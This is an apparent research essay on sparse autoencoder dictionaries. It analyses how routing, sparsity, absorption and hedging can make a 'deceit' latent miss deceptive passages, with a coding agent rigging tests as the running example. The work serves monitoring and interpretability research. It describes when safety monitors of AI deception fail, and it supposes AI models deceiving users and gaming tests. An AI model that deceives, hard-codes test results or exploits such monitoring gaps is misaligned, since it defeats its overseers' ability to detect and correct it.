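### When a sub-dictionary keeps a concept

A small model gives a rough idea of when each of these happens. It is a home-made simplification, not a published result.

Suppose a concept has a direction of length one and appears in input $x$ with strength $z(x)$. If no available latent covers that direction, the squared error on $x$ is larger by $z(x)^2$. A latent for the concept in the sub-dictionary of region $r$ therefore removes a total error of

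$$W_r = \sum_{x \in r} z(x)^2 .$$

This quantity, $W_r$, is the concept's worth in region $r$, and $W$ is its sum over all regions. Each sub-dictionary has a fixed number of latents, and training assigns them to the concepts with the highest worth in its region. The sub-dictionary keeps a concept if $W_r > \tau$, where the threshold $\tau$ is the highest worth among the concepts left out.

The model assumes that the regions are fixed, that different concepts have perpendicular directions (so their worths add up), and that a slot among the active latents is free whenever a concept is present. It also assumes that training finds the best set of latents and that $\tau$ is the same in the flat dictionary and in every sub-dictionary.

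With 16 regions and a threshold of 1, an evenly spread concept worth 160 in total is worth 10 in each region, so the routed dictionary stores it 16 times where a flat one stores it once. An evenly spread concept worth 8 in total is worth only 0.5 in each region, so the flat dictionary keeps it but no sub-dictionary does. If 90 per cent of that concept's occurrences are in one region, it is worth 7.2 there and about 0.05 in each of the others. Only that region's sub-dictionary keeps it, so the routed dictionary misses the remaining 10 per cent of occurrences.

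With $m$ regions, a routed dictionary keeps an evenly spread concept only if $W > m\tau$, and then it keeps $m$ copies. Partitioning therefore loses evenly spread concepts with $W$ between $\tau$ and $m\tau$. The model predicts that common concepts are duplicated, rare concepts spread across many regions are dropped, and rare concepts confined to one region are kept.

Intent to deceive is plausibly both rare and widely spread, which is the worst combination. Suppose that a deceit latent removes 0.01 units of error on each of the 1,000 deceptive passages in the invented set. It would remove 6 units in a region containing the 600 English chats, 1.5 in a region containing the 150 coding cases, and 0.5 in each of five regions if the other 250 passages are divided evenly among five languages. The dictionary then has a deceit latent in each of the first two regions and none in the other five. Monitoring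 both latents together catches 750 passages, and nothing in the dictionary shows that the other 250 are missed.

Researchers can test the prediction about common concepts by counting near-identical decoder directions in Switch SAEs. The prediction about dropped concepts is harder to test because a dropped concept has no latent to count.

Two of the model's assumptions probably matter most. The first is that all copies are identical. In practice, each sub-dictionary fits its latent to its own inputs, so a copy in the Python region is likely to pick up some of the Python direction. If it picks up enough, the copies look like split latents and a search for duplicates misses them. The second assumption is that the regions are fixed, but the router actually learns along with the sub-dictionaries. Although it could learn to send all deceptive inputs to one region, I expect learned regions to follow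 topic, language and format. A deceptive Python passage sent to a deception region would lose the latents for Python, which usually account for far more of its activation than deceit does.

### What moves the threshold

The threshold depends on how many concepts there are and how many latents are available to represent them. Suppose the $i$-th most valuable concept is worth $24{,}576/i$, so that a flat dictionary of 24,576 latents has a threshold of 1. Suppose also that, at every level of worth, half the concepts are spread evenly over 16 regions and each of the others occurs in only one region.

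Each sub-dictionary of 1,536 latents then keeps 768 widespread concepts and 768 local ones, again with a threshold of 1. All 16 store the same 768 widespread concepts, so copies of these fill half the routed dictionary. It represents 13,056 different concepts where the flat dictionary represents 24,576, and all 11,520 that it loses are widespread. (The thresholds agree only because of the distribution chosen here. If worth fell off more steeply, the routed threshold would be higher than the flat one, and if it fell off more gently, lower.)

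Duplicates raise the threshold because they occupy latents that other concepts could use. If a separate store held one copy of each of those 768 common concepts, and the total number of latents stayed the same, the threshold in each region would fall from 1 to 0.68.

Designers usually train a router to use its sub-dictionaries about equally often, because otherwise a few may take nearly all the inputs. This load balancing evens out the thresholds, which are higher in busy regions because more concepts compete for the same 1,536 latents. But it also forces boundaries through natural groups. Suppose English prose makes up half of all inputs, and a concept worth 6 occurs only there. A single large region would keep the concept if the threshold were below 6. A balanced router has to divide English prose among eight regions. The concept is worth 0.75 in each, so all eight drop it.

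### Searching more than one cell

Boundary effects occurred on a large scale in image search. In the 2000s, systems for finding a building in a photo collection commonly described small patches of each picture with vectors of 128 numbers, then replaced each vector with the nearest of up to a million codewords. Researchers called the codewords visual words because a text search engine could use them to index the pictures. Philbin, Chum and colleagues pointed out in *Lost in Quantization* (2008) that this hard assignment treats two patches as identical if they share a word and as totally different if they don't, however close their vectors are.

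Their remedy was soft assignment, which gives each patch its three nearest words and weights closer words more heavily. They tested it with 55 queries for Oxford landmarks in a collection of 5,062 photographs. Mean average precision, which reaches 1 when every correct picture ranks above every wrong one, rose from 0.614 to 0.673. With a vocabulary built from pictures of Paris, it rose from 0.403 to 0.494. This larger gain is encouraging for monitoring, where the inputs that matter may differ from the training data. Soft assignment also tripled the size of the index, from 36 to 108 megabytes.

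A tree-structured vocabulary did much worse in the same tests, scoring 0.422 at best. Philbin and colleagues attribute this partly to the decision boundaries that each level of the tree adds, which suggests that gated dictionaries may have a similar problem.

Databases that search for similar vectors have the same difficulty. They sort the stored vectors into cells and compare a query only with those in the nearest cells. In *The Inverted Multi-Index*, Babenko and Lempitsky note that most queries in high dimensions lie near a boundary, so searching a single cell may miss many close neighbours. In *SPANN*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2021) found that searching 6 cells in a set of a million image vectors was enough to find the nearest neighbour for 80 per cent of queries, but reaching 99 per cent took 114 cells. Their system therefore searches a further cell only if its centre is almost as close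 to the query as the nearest centre.

The equivalent for a dictionary is to open several sub-dictionaries per input, and perhaps more when the router's top scores are close. In the threshold model, this only partly solves the problem. An evenly spread concept worth 12 is worth 0.75 per region, so it drops out when the router opens one sub-dictionary. If the router opens two at random, each sub-dictionary receives an eighth of the inputs, and the first copy is worth 1.5. Later copies are worth less, because some of their inputs already have a copy open. With the threshold still at 1, a sixth copy is not worthwhile, and the first five cover 54 per cent of the occurrences. The threshold would rise somewhat, since every latent is now available for more inputs.

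Opening the router's second-choice sub-dictionary also works best when the missing latent is in a neighbouring region. Philbin and colleagues describe a case where a little noise can flip the estimate of an image patch's main orientation, on which their patch descriptions depend, and move the vector to a distant part of the space. They tried to handle such jumps by averaging over 50 distorted versions of each patch, but this scored only 0.640, below ordinary soft assignment. Deceit in a refund chat and deceit in a Python test may be similarly far apart for a router that sorts by topic. If so, the router's second choice for the Python test is more likely to be another sub-dictionary for code than the one for customer service.

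### Deliberate copies

A database can store some vectors in more than one cell instead of searching more cells. Chen and colleagues copy a vector to another cell only if it is nearly as close to that cell's centre as to its own, with at most eight copies in their experiments. They also skip a cell that is too close to one already chosen, since a search would probably open both anyway.

Sun, Simcha and colleagues (2024), in *SOAR*, found that the obvious choice for a second copy, the next-nearest cell, is often a poor one. Let $r$ be the vector from the centre of a stored item's cell to the item itself. Searches tend to miss the item when the query points in the direction of $r$, because the centre then looks like a worse match than the item is. If the second centre lies in the same direction from the item as the first, the same queries miss both copies. So they choose the second cell, with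 offset $r'$, to minimise

$$\lVert r'\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert \mathrm{proj}_r\, r'\rVert^2 ,$$

where the second term penalises an offset parallel to the first. This improved search at a cost of 5 to 20 per cent more memory. For a routed dictionary, the analogous rule would be to put a spare deceit latent where the router sends the deceptive inputs that the existing latent misses, rather than in the most similar sub-dictionary.

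Copies require much more storage in a deep tree. Sun and colleagues describe spill trees, an older design that may copy an item at every level, so the number of copies can double with each level. Storage sometimes grew more than a hundredfold. A gated dictionary that copied general latents into both branches at each level would have the same problem.

A tree can avoid copies by going back to check other branches. In the three-cell example, choosing the nearest codeword from any branch lowers the error from 0.0130 to about 0.0116. That recovers about 39 per cent of the loss, and the rest remains because the codewords are in the wrong places. Santipach and Mamat (2011), in *Tree-Structured Random Vector Quantization for Limited-Feedback Wireless Channels*, used this kind of search to choose antenna settings from a codebook. It found the codeword nearest to the ideal setting with a fraction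 of the work of a full search. With small codebooks, performance still suffered significantly because the nearest codeword didn't always give the best signal. Similarly, a dictionary that searches every branch could find the lowest reconstruction error and still choose a fused latent over the one for deceit.

### Sharing entries between regions

*Constrained-storage quantization of multiple vector sources by codebook sharing* (Chan and Gersho, 1991) introduced codebook sharing, the compromise described earlier, to save memory when a coder handles several kinds of signal. *Variable-length constrained-storage tree-structured vector quantization* (Bayazit and Pearlman) later applied the idea to trees whose branches differ in depth.

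Sharing whole codebooks is rather coarse, because two sources may have only some codewords in common. Ramakrishnan, Rose and Gersho (1998), in *Constrained-storage vector quantization with a universal codebook*, keep one pool of codewords and let each source use any subset of it. Their patent, *Universal codebook vector quantization with constrained storage*, gives an example in which one source uses codewords 1, 2 and 3 and another uses 3, 4, 5 and 7. The design procedure alternates between picking the best subset of the current pool for each source and moving every codeword to the weighted average of the training vectors that use it, across all sources. The patent also covers classified quantization, with each class as a source.

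A dictionary built this way would have one pool of latents, and each region would have a list of the latents it may use. Deceit would need only one decoder direction, however many regions listed its latent, and a monitor could watch that single latent. For 24,576 latents and 16 regions, the lists take only 48 kilobytes.

A simpler design has one shared sub-dictionary that is always open, plus a routed one. It has precedents in object recognition. *Learning Inter-related Visual Dictionary for Object Recognition* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues) learns a common dictionary for a group of similar-looking categories and a specific one for each category. *Fast Low-rank Shared Dictionary Learning for Image Classification* (Vu and Monga, 2016) also combines shared and class-specific dictionaries.

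The threshold model allows a rough comparison of these designs. All the dictionaries below store 24,576 latents, and the concepts have the same distribution as before.

| Design | Widespread concepts kept | Local concepts kept | Scores computed per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 12,288 | 12,288 | 24,576 |
| Routed, 16 parts | 768 | 12,288 | 1,552 |
| Routed, with 768 shared latents | 1,128 | 18,048 | 2,272 |
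| Routed, with 12,288 shared latents | 12,288 | 12,288 | 13,072 |
| One pool, overlapping lists | 1,446 | 23,130 | 2,907 |

A small shared part removes about half of the duplication but adds few rare, widespread concepts. Half of the latents it frees go to local concepts, and the other half go to only 360 additional widespread concepts, with 16 copies of each. Overlapping lists have the same weakness, even though they remove all duplicates. This is because a widespread concept needs a score on every input, while a local one needs a score on only a sixteenth of them, so keeping a widespread concept takes 16 times as much computation as keeping an equally valuable local one. To keep all the widespread concepts, the shared part has to hold half the dictionary, and routing then saves less than half of the computation.

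In this model, fixing duplication and recovering dropped concepts are largely separate problems. A designer could reserve a place for deceit in the shared part, but would have to know the concept beforehand, as with a weighted error.

### Penalties on similar latents

Ramírez, Sprechmann and Sapiro (2010), in *Classification and Clustering via Dictionary Learning with Structured Incoherence and Shared Features*, provide direct evidence that separate dictionaries learn the same common entries. They trained one sparse dictionary per class, for example one for each handwritten digit, and assigned a new image to the class whose dictionary described it best, counting both the error and the size of the coefficients. To keep the dictionaries different, they added a penalty

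$$\eta \sum_{i \ne j} \lVert D_i^{\top} D_j \rVert_F^2 ,$$

which grows with the similarity between the entries of dictionaries $D_i$ and $D_j$. The entries for features common to all classes still tended to appear almost unchanged in several dictionaries. This is the duplication that the threshold model predicts, though with classes chosen by people rather than regions learned by a router.

The penalty reduced the error rate from 6.9 to 3.0 per cent when they grouped unlabelled images of the digits 0 to 5, and from 6.0 to 1.5 per cent for spoken letters. They ignored the remaining duplicates, which they defined as entries whose similarity to one in another dictionary exceeded 0.95, because an entry that fits every class doesn't help to tell the classes apart.

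Applying the same penalty to a routed SAE could make monitoring worse. Without the penalty, all 16 sub-dictionaries store the evenly spread concept worth 160, and each copy removes 10 units of error. If the penalty is one unit for every pair of identical latents, a tenth copy would add 9 units of penalty and displace another latent worth 1, which cancels its benefit. Nine sub-dictionaries would therefore keep the concept, and the other seven, which handle 44 per cent of its occurrences, would lose it. Training could also avoid most of the penalty by mixing the setting into each copy, which splits the concept but makes the dictionary appear to have fewer duplicates. If each copy is equal parts concept and setting, the cosine between two copies falls to 0.5 and the penalty for the pair falls to a quarter.

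Ramírez and colleagues compared sub-dictionaries to discard shared entries. To find a concept, it is more useful to keep those entries, because latents that recur across sub-dictionaries are candidates for general concepts. A monitor can treat each group of matching latents as one latent.

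## When sparsity alone splits a concept: proofs and synthetic data

Training can leave even a flat dictionary, which has no internal boundaries, without a working latent for a general concept. The cause is the sparsity constraint, which either limits the number of active latents or penalizes their size. Suppose for now that test-rigging, the earlier case of a coding agent that hard-codes expected test results, never occurs without deceit. Let $p$ and $c$ be perpendicular unit vectors, where $p$ is the direction for deceit and $c$ is the direction for whatever distinguishes test-rigging from other deceit. An ordinary lie contributes $p$ to the activation, and test-rigging contributes $p + c$.

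### The arithmetic of absorption

A faithful dictionary stores $p$ and $c$ and represents test-rigging with both. Another dictionary of the same size stores $p$ and the fused direction $(p+c)/\sqrt2$, and represents test-rigging with the fused latent alone. Earlier SAEs penalised L1, which sums the values of the active latents, whereas L0 only counts them.

| Latents stored | Code for $p$ | Code for $p+c$ | L0 on $p+c$ | L1 on $p+c$ |
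|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ and $c$ | $p$ at 1 | $p$ at 1, $c$ at 1 | 2 | 2 |
| $p$ and $(p+c)/\sqrt2$ | $p$ at 1 | fused latent at $\sqrt2$ | 1 | $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both inputs exactly, but the fused dictionary is sparser by either measure. The example has no router or tree. If the 150 coding cases in the invented set of 1,000 deceptive passages are all test-rigging, the faithful dictionary has 1,150 latent activations for deceit across the set, and the fused one has 1,000.

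The second dictionary can replace the first without an extra latent only because test-rigging implies deceit. If $c$ sometimes occurred without $p$, the second dictionary could reproduce it only by subtracting $p$ from the fused direction. Most SAEs don't allow negative activations, so they would need a third latent.

A simple encoder can do this. If the parent latent's encoder weights are $p - c$, its score is 1 on an ordinary lie and 0 on test-rigging. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses a similar construction to prove that absorption is possible. The proof scales down the parent's encoder until the sub-concept that activates it least falls below the threshold, then adds a latent for that sub-concept. In the example above, the parent's decoder direction is still exactly $p$, so anyone who inspected only decoder directions would see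 a perfect deceit latent and miss that it doesn't fire on test-rigging.

Absorption can also be partial. Suppose test-rigging contributes $p + tc$, with $t$ below 1. The fused dictionary then needs both latents, the fused one at $\sqrt2\,t$ and the parent at $1 - t$. L0 is 2 with or without fusion, but fusion lowers L1 from $1 + t$ to about $1 + 0.41t$. An L1 penalty therefore favors partial absorption, whereas an L0 penalty favors absorption only when the parent stops firing entirely. At $t = 0.5$ the parent, which is the deceit latent, fires at half its usual strength, and a monitor with a fixed alarm threshold may miss it.

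Sparsity also explains why the narrow latents of a split concept hardly overlap. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) points out that an input in the overlap would activate several of them at once.

### When a latent is stable

The table compares two finished dictionaries, but training has to get from one to the other. Start from the faithful dictionary and tilt the child's decoder direction slightly towards the parent, so that it is proportional to $c + \varepsilon p$. On test-rigging, the parent latent can now fire at $1 - \varepsilon$ and the reconstruction is still exact. The L1 cost is

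$$1 - \varepsilon + \sqrt{1 + \varepsilon^2},$$

which falls steadily from 2 at $\varepsilon = 0$ to $\sqrt2$ at $\varepsilon = 1$, where absorption is complete. With an L1 penalty, then, the path from the faithful dictionary to the fused one is downhill all the way.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives a general condition that rules out such downhill paths. The objective is the classical one,

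$$\min\; \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert Wz + b - x\rVert_2^2 + 2\lambda \lVert z\rVert_1\big], \qquad z \ge 0,$$

where each column of $W$ has length one and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Dorrell makes no assumption about how the data arise, but does assume that the activations $z$ are the best possible for each input, which an ordinary SAE encoder only approximates.

Take one latent $d$ and consider only the inputs $i$ on which it is off. At an optimum there must be weights $y_i \ge 0$ on those inputs, adding up to one, such that for every other latent $j$

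$$1 - \cos\theta_{dj} = \sum_{i:\, z_d^{[i]} = 0} y_i\, \frac{z_j^{[i]}}{\mathrm{mean}(z_j)},$$

where $\theta_{dj}$ is the angle between the two decoder directions and the mean runs over all inputs, including those where $j$ is off. The possible weighted averages of a set of points form its convex hull, so this is a convex-hull condition. For just two latents that are sometimes both off, it reduces to

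$$1 - \cos\theta_{dj} \;\le\; \max_{i:\, z_d^{[i]} = 0} \frac{z_j^{[i]}}{\mathrm{mean}(z_j)} .$$

If the directions are perpendicular, the left side is 1, so latent $j$ must at some point reach its own average activation while $d$ is off.

A strict child latent never satisfies this inequality. In Dorrell's example, a "labrador" latent fires only when a "dog" latent does. When "dog" is off, "labrador" is always zero, so the right side is 0 and the inequality holds only if the cosine is 1, which would make the two latents the same. No optimal dictionary of this kind therefore contains both a parent latent and its strict child, however distinct their directions are in the model.

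A dictionary can satisfy the condition by splitting or by absorption, and Dorrell shows that the two are much alike. In splitting, the dictionary stores each breed of dog separately, which gives mutually exclusive latents. If these latents are also perpendicular, they satisfy the condition as long as some inputs contain no dog. In absorption, the "dog" latent stays but fires only on dogs without their own latent, so it becomes one more exclusive category. Similarly, a deceit latent that no longer fires on coding cases represents only the deceit that has no more specific latent.

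Widening the dictionary makes this worse. If two latents with different directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ fire at $z_1$ and $z_2$ on one input, a single latent pointing along their sum gives the same reconstruction with an L1 penalty of $\lVert z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 \rVert$, which is always less than $z_1 + z_2$. This argument doesn't require a hierarchy. With enough latents, the dictionary with the lowest L1 penalty for the same reconstruction has one latent for every direction in which the data lie, measured from the offset $b$, and each input activates at most one of them. Such a dictionary is a codebook whose entries can be scaled, and it splits general concepts as much as any other codebook does.

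Dorrell tested the pairwise condition on an L1-trained SAE with 24,576 latents from the middle of GPT-2 small. Roughly 3,700 latents were active on more than 0.5 per cent of tokens, and none of the 14 million ordered pairs among them violated the condition. A lower cutoff gave 77 million pairs, also with no violations. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a pair can pass if the child fires without the parent on just one token. A latent for deceit would also probably fire too rarely to be included in the test.

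The test does fail when the data change. Dorrell applied the same SAE to activations from other layers of the model and found 146 violating pairs four layers earlier and 22 two layers earlier. Violations also appeared on code and on French and German text. For example, one latent responds to foreign words in English text, such as "résumé", and others respond to ordinary English grammar, almost always while the first is off. On French text, the first latent fires so widely that the grammar latents fire only when it does. Two latents that were independent in training thus become parent and child, even though the dictionary is unchanged. An auditor who worked out from English prose how a deceit latent relates to its neighbours couldn't assume that the same relations hold in code.

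### The HiPACE boundary

The dog and labrador example has one parent and one child, but several children may be active at once. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when a shared latent is worthwhile in that case. They give a family a common direction $v$ and give each child $i$ its own perpendicular direction $r_i$, all of length one. Child $i$ contributes $v + \alpha r_i$, where $\alpha$ measures how distinctive the children are. If $k$ children are active, the activation is

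$$x = k v + \alpha \sum_{i \in S} r_i ,$$

with $S$ the set of active children. The cost is the squared error plus $\lambda$ for each active latent. (This $\lambda$ is a price per latent, whereas Dorrell's multiplies activation values.)

One option is to store every child as its own latent, with direction $v + \alpha r_i$. That gives no error and $k$ active latents, at a cost of $\lambda k$. The other option is to store only $v$, which takes one latent but loses all the distinctive parts, at a cost of $\alpha^2 k + \lambda$. The two costs are equal at

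$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

Above this boundary the shared latent alone is cheaper, and below it the child latents are.

An auditor would want a third option, which the theorem doesn't cover, with one latent for $v$ and one for each $r_i$. This option has no error and $k + 1$ active latents. For $\alpha^2 = 0.25$ and three active children, the boundary is at 0.375 and the losses are as follows.

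| Price per latent $\lambda$ | Child latents only | Shared latent only | Shared latent plus distinctive parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 1.20 |
| 0.375 | 1.125 | 1.125 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 2.00 |

The full hierarchy's loss is always $\lambda$ higher than that of the child latents alone, so it is never optimal. Depending on $\lambda$, the best dictionary has the general concept or the specific ones, but not both.

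A passage that contains a false refund confirmation probably doesn't also contain a rigged test, so for deceit the number of active children, $k$, is usually 1. Storing the child then adds $\lambda$ to the loss, while storing the shared direction adds $\alpha^2 + \lambda$, so the child latents give a lower loss whatever the value of $\lambda$. In this model, the dictionary will split kinds of deceit that rarely occur together, provided it has room for all of them.

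Zhang and colleagues use "absorption" to mean that the shared direction replaces the child latents. The word usually means nearly the reverse, that a child latent takes over cases from the parent. The difference matters for safety because absorption in the HiPACE sense leaves a general deceit latent that catches every case and loses only the distinction between kinds, which would suit a monitor quite well. Zhang and colleagues list the two meanings separately and say that the boundary doesn't predict absorption in the usual sense.

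On 30 combinations of family size and $\alpha^2$, the crossover was always within 15 per cent of the predicted boundary, with a median error of 2.6 per cent. But this check compared the same two costs that define the boundary, sample by sample, so it mainly confirms that one typical value of $k$ can stand for a mixture of values. Trained TopK SAEs are a more serious test, and they matched the prediction to within one step in the number of active latents in 12 of 16 cases. All four misses were in the largest families, which had 16 children. There, the trained dictionaries kept a parent latent alongside latents for distinctive parts, a mixture that the cost comparison rules out.

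The evidence from a real model, the small open language model Pythia-160m, is mixed. Zhang and colleagues preregistered a test that required a correlation of −0.6 or lower, but found +0.41. They traced this to an effect of family size and used 50 word families to develop a new measure. It compares decoder directions with family and child directions, and takes a different form at each layer. They fixed the measure before applying it to unseen families, where it gave correlations of −0.61 at one layer and −0.91 at another, far outside what random groupings produced. These results support some family structure in the dictionary, but provide little support for the exact boundary.

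Zhang and colleagues also consider nested dictionaries. If the innermost level fixes its latent to $v$, the only remaining choice is whether to give each distinctive part its own latent, which lowers the loss whenever $\lambda$ is below $\alpha^2$. At $\lambda = 0.2$ in the table, such a dictionary would use the full hierarchy, with a loss of 0.80, although child latents alone would give a loss of 0.60. The nested objective therefore keeps a general latent that plain sparsity would remove. This argument depends on the innermost latent being fixed to $v$, which they assume but don't prove.

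### Training that misses the optimum

These results describe the best dictionary for an objective, but training may not find it. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) ran an experiment to find out when trained SAEs recover the true features and when they merge them. The mathematician Lionel Levine had specified the experiment in a research agenda. His agenda includes a proof that, with one parent and one child, the optimal dictionary has one latent along the parent and one along the normalised sum of the two, which is the fused dictionary of the first table.

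The data have 256 features in 64 dimensions. Each feature is present with probability 1/32, at a random strength between 1 and 2. The features form 128 pairs, and in a chosen fraction of the pairs, one feature (the child) can be present only when the other (the parent) is. Plascencia trained SAEs with an L1 penalty and 128, 256 or 512 latents. A dictionary counted as a recovery if every feature had its own latent with a cosine of at least 0.95 to it, and as a merge if some latent was very close to a combination of two features.

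Neither ever happened. Plascencia trained 200 SAEs exactly as specified, covering 10 of the 165 planned settings, and another 3,300 with a faster optimiser, covering all 165. In the 200 exact runs, reconstruction was nearly perfect, yet the median cosine between a feature and its best latent was only about 0.5 to 0.7. The dictionaries also used far too many latents. At the setting with the best alignment, inputs contained about 6 true features on average but activated about 115 latents. Plascencia calls this the diffuse phase. Training for twice as long raised the median cosine only from 0.727 to 0.729.

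The fraction of nested pairs made almost no difference, even when every feature belonged to a nested pair. The design can't fully separate the effect of nesting from that of rarity, because a nested child is also 32 times less common. Dictionary size had a larger effect. At one setting, doubling the dictionary from 256 to 512 latents raised the share of features with a close match from 0.1 to 3.6 per cent, and 5 of the 20 larger dictionaries split a feature over several latents.

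For an auditor, the diffuse phase would be worse than absorption. An absorbed deceit latent still detects most deceit, whereas nearly every concept is missing from these dictionaries and the reconstruction error doesn't reveal this. SAEs on language models are probably not in this phase, though. Other toy experiments, including those behind the Matryoshka SAE, found latents aligned with features. Plascencia suggests two possible reasons for the different result. The setting was unusually crowded, with one active feature for every 8 dimensions when no pairs were nested, and the SAEs had none of the usual measures against dead latents.

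### A larger benchmark

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses synthetic data closer in scale to a language model. The data has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 present at a time. A few features are common and most are rare. Of these features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, in which each parent has up to four children. A child can be present only with its parent, and siblings never appear together. There are also weaker correlations between features.

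They trained five kinds of SAE with 4,096 latents on 200 million samples each. They scored each latent by matching it to the feature closest to its decoder direction and computing its F1. F1 combines precision (the share of the latent's firings that are correct) with recall (the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent fires on), and a perfect latent scores 1.

Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an average F1 of about 0.88. Classifiers trained with labels on the same activations averaged 0.974, so the dictionaries didn't extract all the available information. Allowing more active latents raised recall and lowered precision. Every feature in the benchmark is a fixed direction by construction, so concepts that aren't directions can't explain these shortfalls.

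Better reconstruction didn't mean better latents. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed poorly. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time, each to fit what the previous ones left over, reconstructed best, but their latents matched the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the features in fewer dimensions, matching pursuit reconstructed even better while its latents got worse, because it exploited accidental overlaps between directions. A more thorough search for low reconstruction error may therefore not make a dictionary better at finding concepts.

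Two details of the design limit what the Matryoshka result shows. First, the nested groups contained 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents, and the first three sizes match the number of features at each of the trees' top three levels. A designer working on a real model wouldn't know these numbers. Matryoshka SAEs also led on deeper trees with two children per parent, where the match is looser, so their advantage doesn't depend entirely on it. Second, the score averages over latents, not features. With 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, at least three quarters of the features have no latent of their own, and these don't lower the score. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), which trains SAEs on the same data, assumes that they learn roughly the 4,096 most common features and miss the other 12,288. A rare deceit feature could be among those 12,288 without changing the score.

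### Dictionaries that are too narrow

Having too few latents also distorts the ones an SAE has. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025, *Feature Hedging*) trained single-latent SAEs on data with two perpendicular features, $f_1$ and $f_2$. The ideal latent would represent $f_1$ and ignore $f_2$. The trained latent did this when the features were independent, or when they were positively correlated and the L1 penalty was high. In the other cases, it mixed in part of $f_2$, which they call hedging.

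A short calculation accounts for the pattern. Suppose the latent fires, always at the same value, exactly when $f_1$ is present. To minimise the squared error, the offset must equal the average input when the latent is off, and the offset plus the decoder direction must equal the average input when it is on. These are the centroids of k-means again. The decoder direction is therefore

$$f_1 + \big[P(f_2 \mid f_1) - P(f_2 \mid \text{not } f_1)\big]\, f_2 .$$

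| Relation of $f_2$ to $f_1$ | $P(f_2 \mid f_1)$ | $P(f_2 \mid \text{not } f_1)$ | Predicted share of $f_2$ | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | none |
| Child of $f_1$ | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | about a quarter |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 | positive, unless the L1 penalty is high |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | negative |

In the second case, hedging lowers the average squared error from 0.050 to 0.040. Sparsity doesn't affect this result, because one latent is active with or without hedging. A higher L1 penalty removed the hedging only in the third case. When Chanin and colleagues repeated the two correlated cases with two latents, the SAE recovered both features. For a parent and child, Dorrell's analysis likewise implies that an optimal dictionary with a "dog" latent and no "labrador" latent must mix some of the labrador direction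 into "dog".

A wider dictionary therefore has less hedging but more absorption. Hedging is also easier to trigger, because it needs only a correlation, not a strict hierarchy. If 30 per cent of deceptive passages and 2 per cent of other passages are about refunds, and the dictionary has no refund latent, the deceit latent's direction includes 0.28 of the refund direction. Amplifying the deceit latent would then make the model talk about refunds. If the encoder picks up the same mixture, as it did in the experiments, honest messages about refunds would also raise the latent's activation and make a false alarm more likely.

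To measure hedging in real models, where the true features are unknown, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and trained it further. For comparison, they trained the original SAE for equally long without them. If an old latent had been hedging, a new latent should remove its foreign component, so they measured how far the old decoder directions had moved along the new ones, beyond what random directions would give. On Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, hedging was far greater in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer than in larger ones, but still present at 65,536. In one case, a new latent for style sheets in web pages took its largest component from an old latent for the HTML attribute that links to them.

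### Small sub-dictionaries and inner levels

A routed dictionary of 24,576 latents in 16 parts has 1,536 in each, well inside the range where Gemma's dictionaries hedged heavily. That comparison is probably too pessimistic, because each part receives a narrower range of inputs. If a region contained a sixteenth of the concepts, its sub-dictionary would have as many latents per concept as the flat dictionary. Concepts that occur in all regions prevent this, because every sub-dictionary has to store them, hedge them into other latents or leave them out. Chanin and colleagues didn't test routed dictionaries, so how much such dictionaries hedge is an open question.

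Hedging would also make duplicates harder to recognise. The probabilities in the formula are those within a region, so a deceit latent in the chat region picks up refunds and apologies, while its copy in the code region picks up test files and assertions. If each copy takes on 0.28 of three different neighbours, their cosine is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 3 \times 0.28^2} \approx 0.81,$$

which is below Mudide and colleagues' threshold of 0.9.

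In a nested dictionary, an innermost level of 128 latents is in effect a very small SAE, so Matryoshka SAEs hedge more even though they reduce absorption, as Chanin and colleagues point out. Hedging adds some of the child's direction to the parent's encoder and absorption subtracts it, so the two errors can cancel.

Chanin and colleagues tried this by weighting the inner level's loss by $\beta$. In their toy data, a parent is present a quarter of the time, and each of three children is present in 15 per cent of those cases. The parent latent showed absorption at $\beta = 0$ and hedging at very large $\beta$, but was almost exactly right at $\beta = 0.25$. On Gemma-2-2B, they set each level's weight to about three quarters of the next level's, and the resulting dictionaries did better than both flat and standard Matryoshka SAEs on several measures.

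The balance depends on how common each child is. When the three children appeared in 2, 20 and 50 per cent of the parent's cases, no single weight suited them all. The best compromise left a little hedging of the most common child and a little absorption of the rarest. If test-rigging is a rare form of deceit, even a well-balanced nested dictionary would partly absorb it.

### Real concepts and synthetic ones

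With synthetic data, researchers know the true features and can change one thing at a time. This let Chanin and colleagues show that having too few latents causes hedging, and let Plascencia show that longer training doesn't eliminate the diffuse phase in the setting tested. Applying these results to a language model requires assumptions about the model's concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a real model has, how strongly they correlate or how deep their hierarchies go, and that some concepts may not be single directions.

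For deceit, the assumption that matters most is probably the strict hierarchy. A programmer may ask for a function that returns a fixed value as a placeholder, and the agent that writes it deceives nobody. If the model represents this much as it represents test-rigging, $c$ sometimes occurs without $p$. Tilting the child's decoder direction towards deceit then causes an error on the honest cases. Let $q$ be the frequency of $c$ with deceit and $r$ its frequency without. Under Dorrell's objective with a small $\lambda$, the tilt stops at roughly

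$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{\lambda q}{r}.$$

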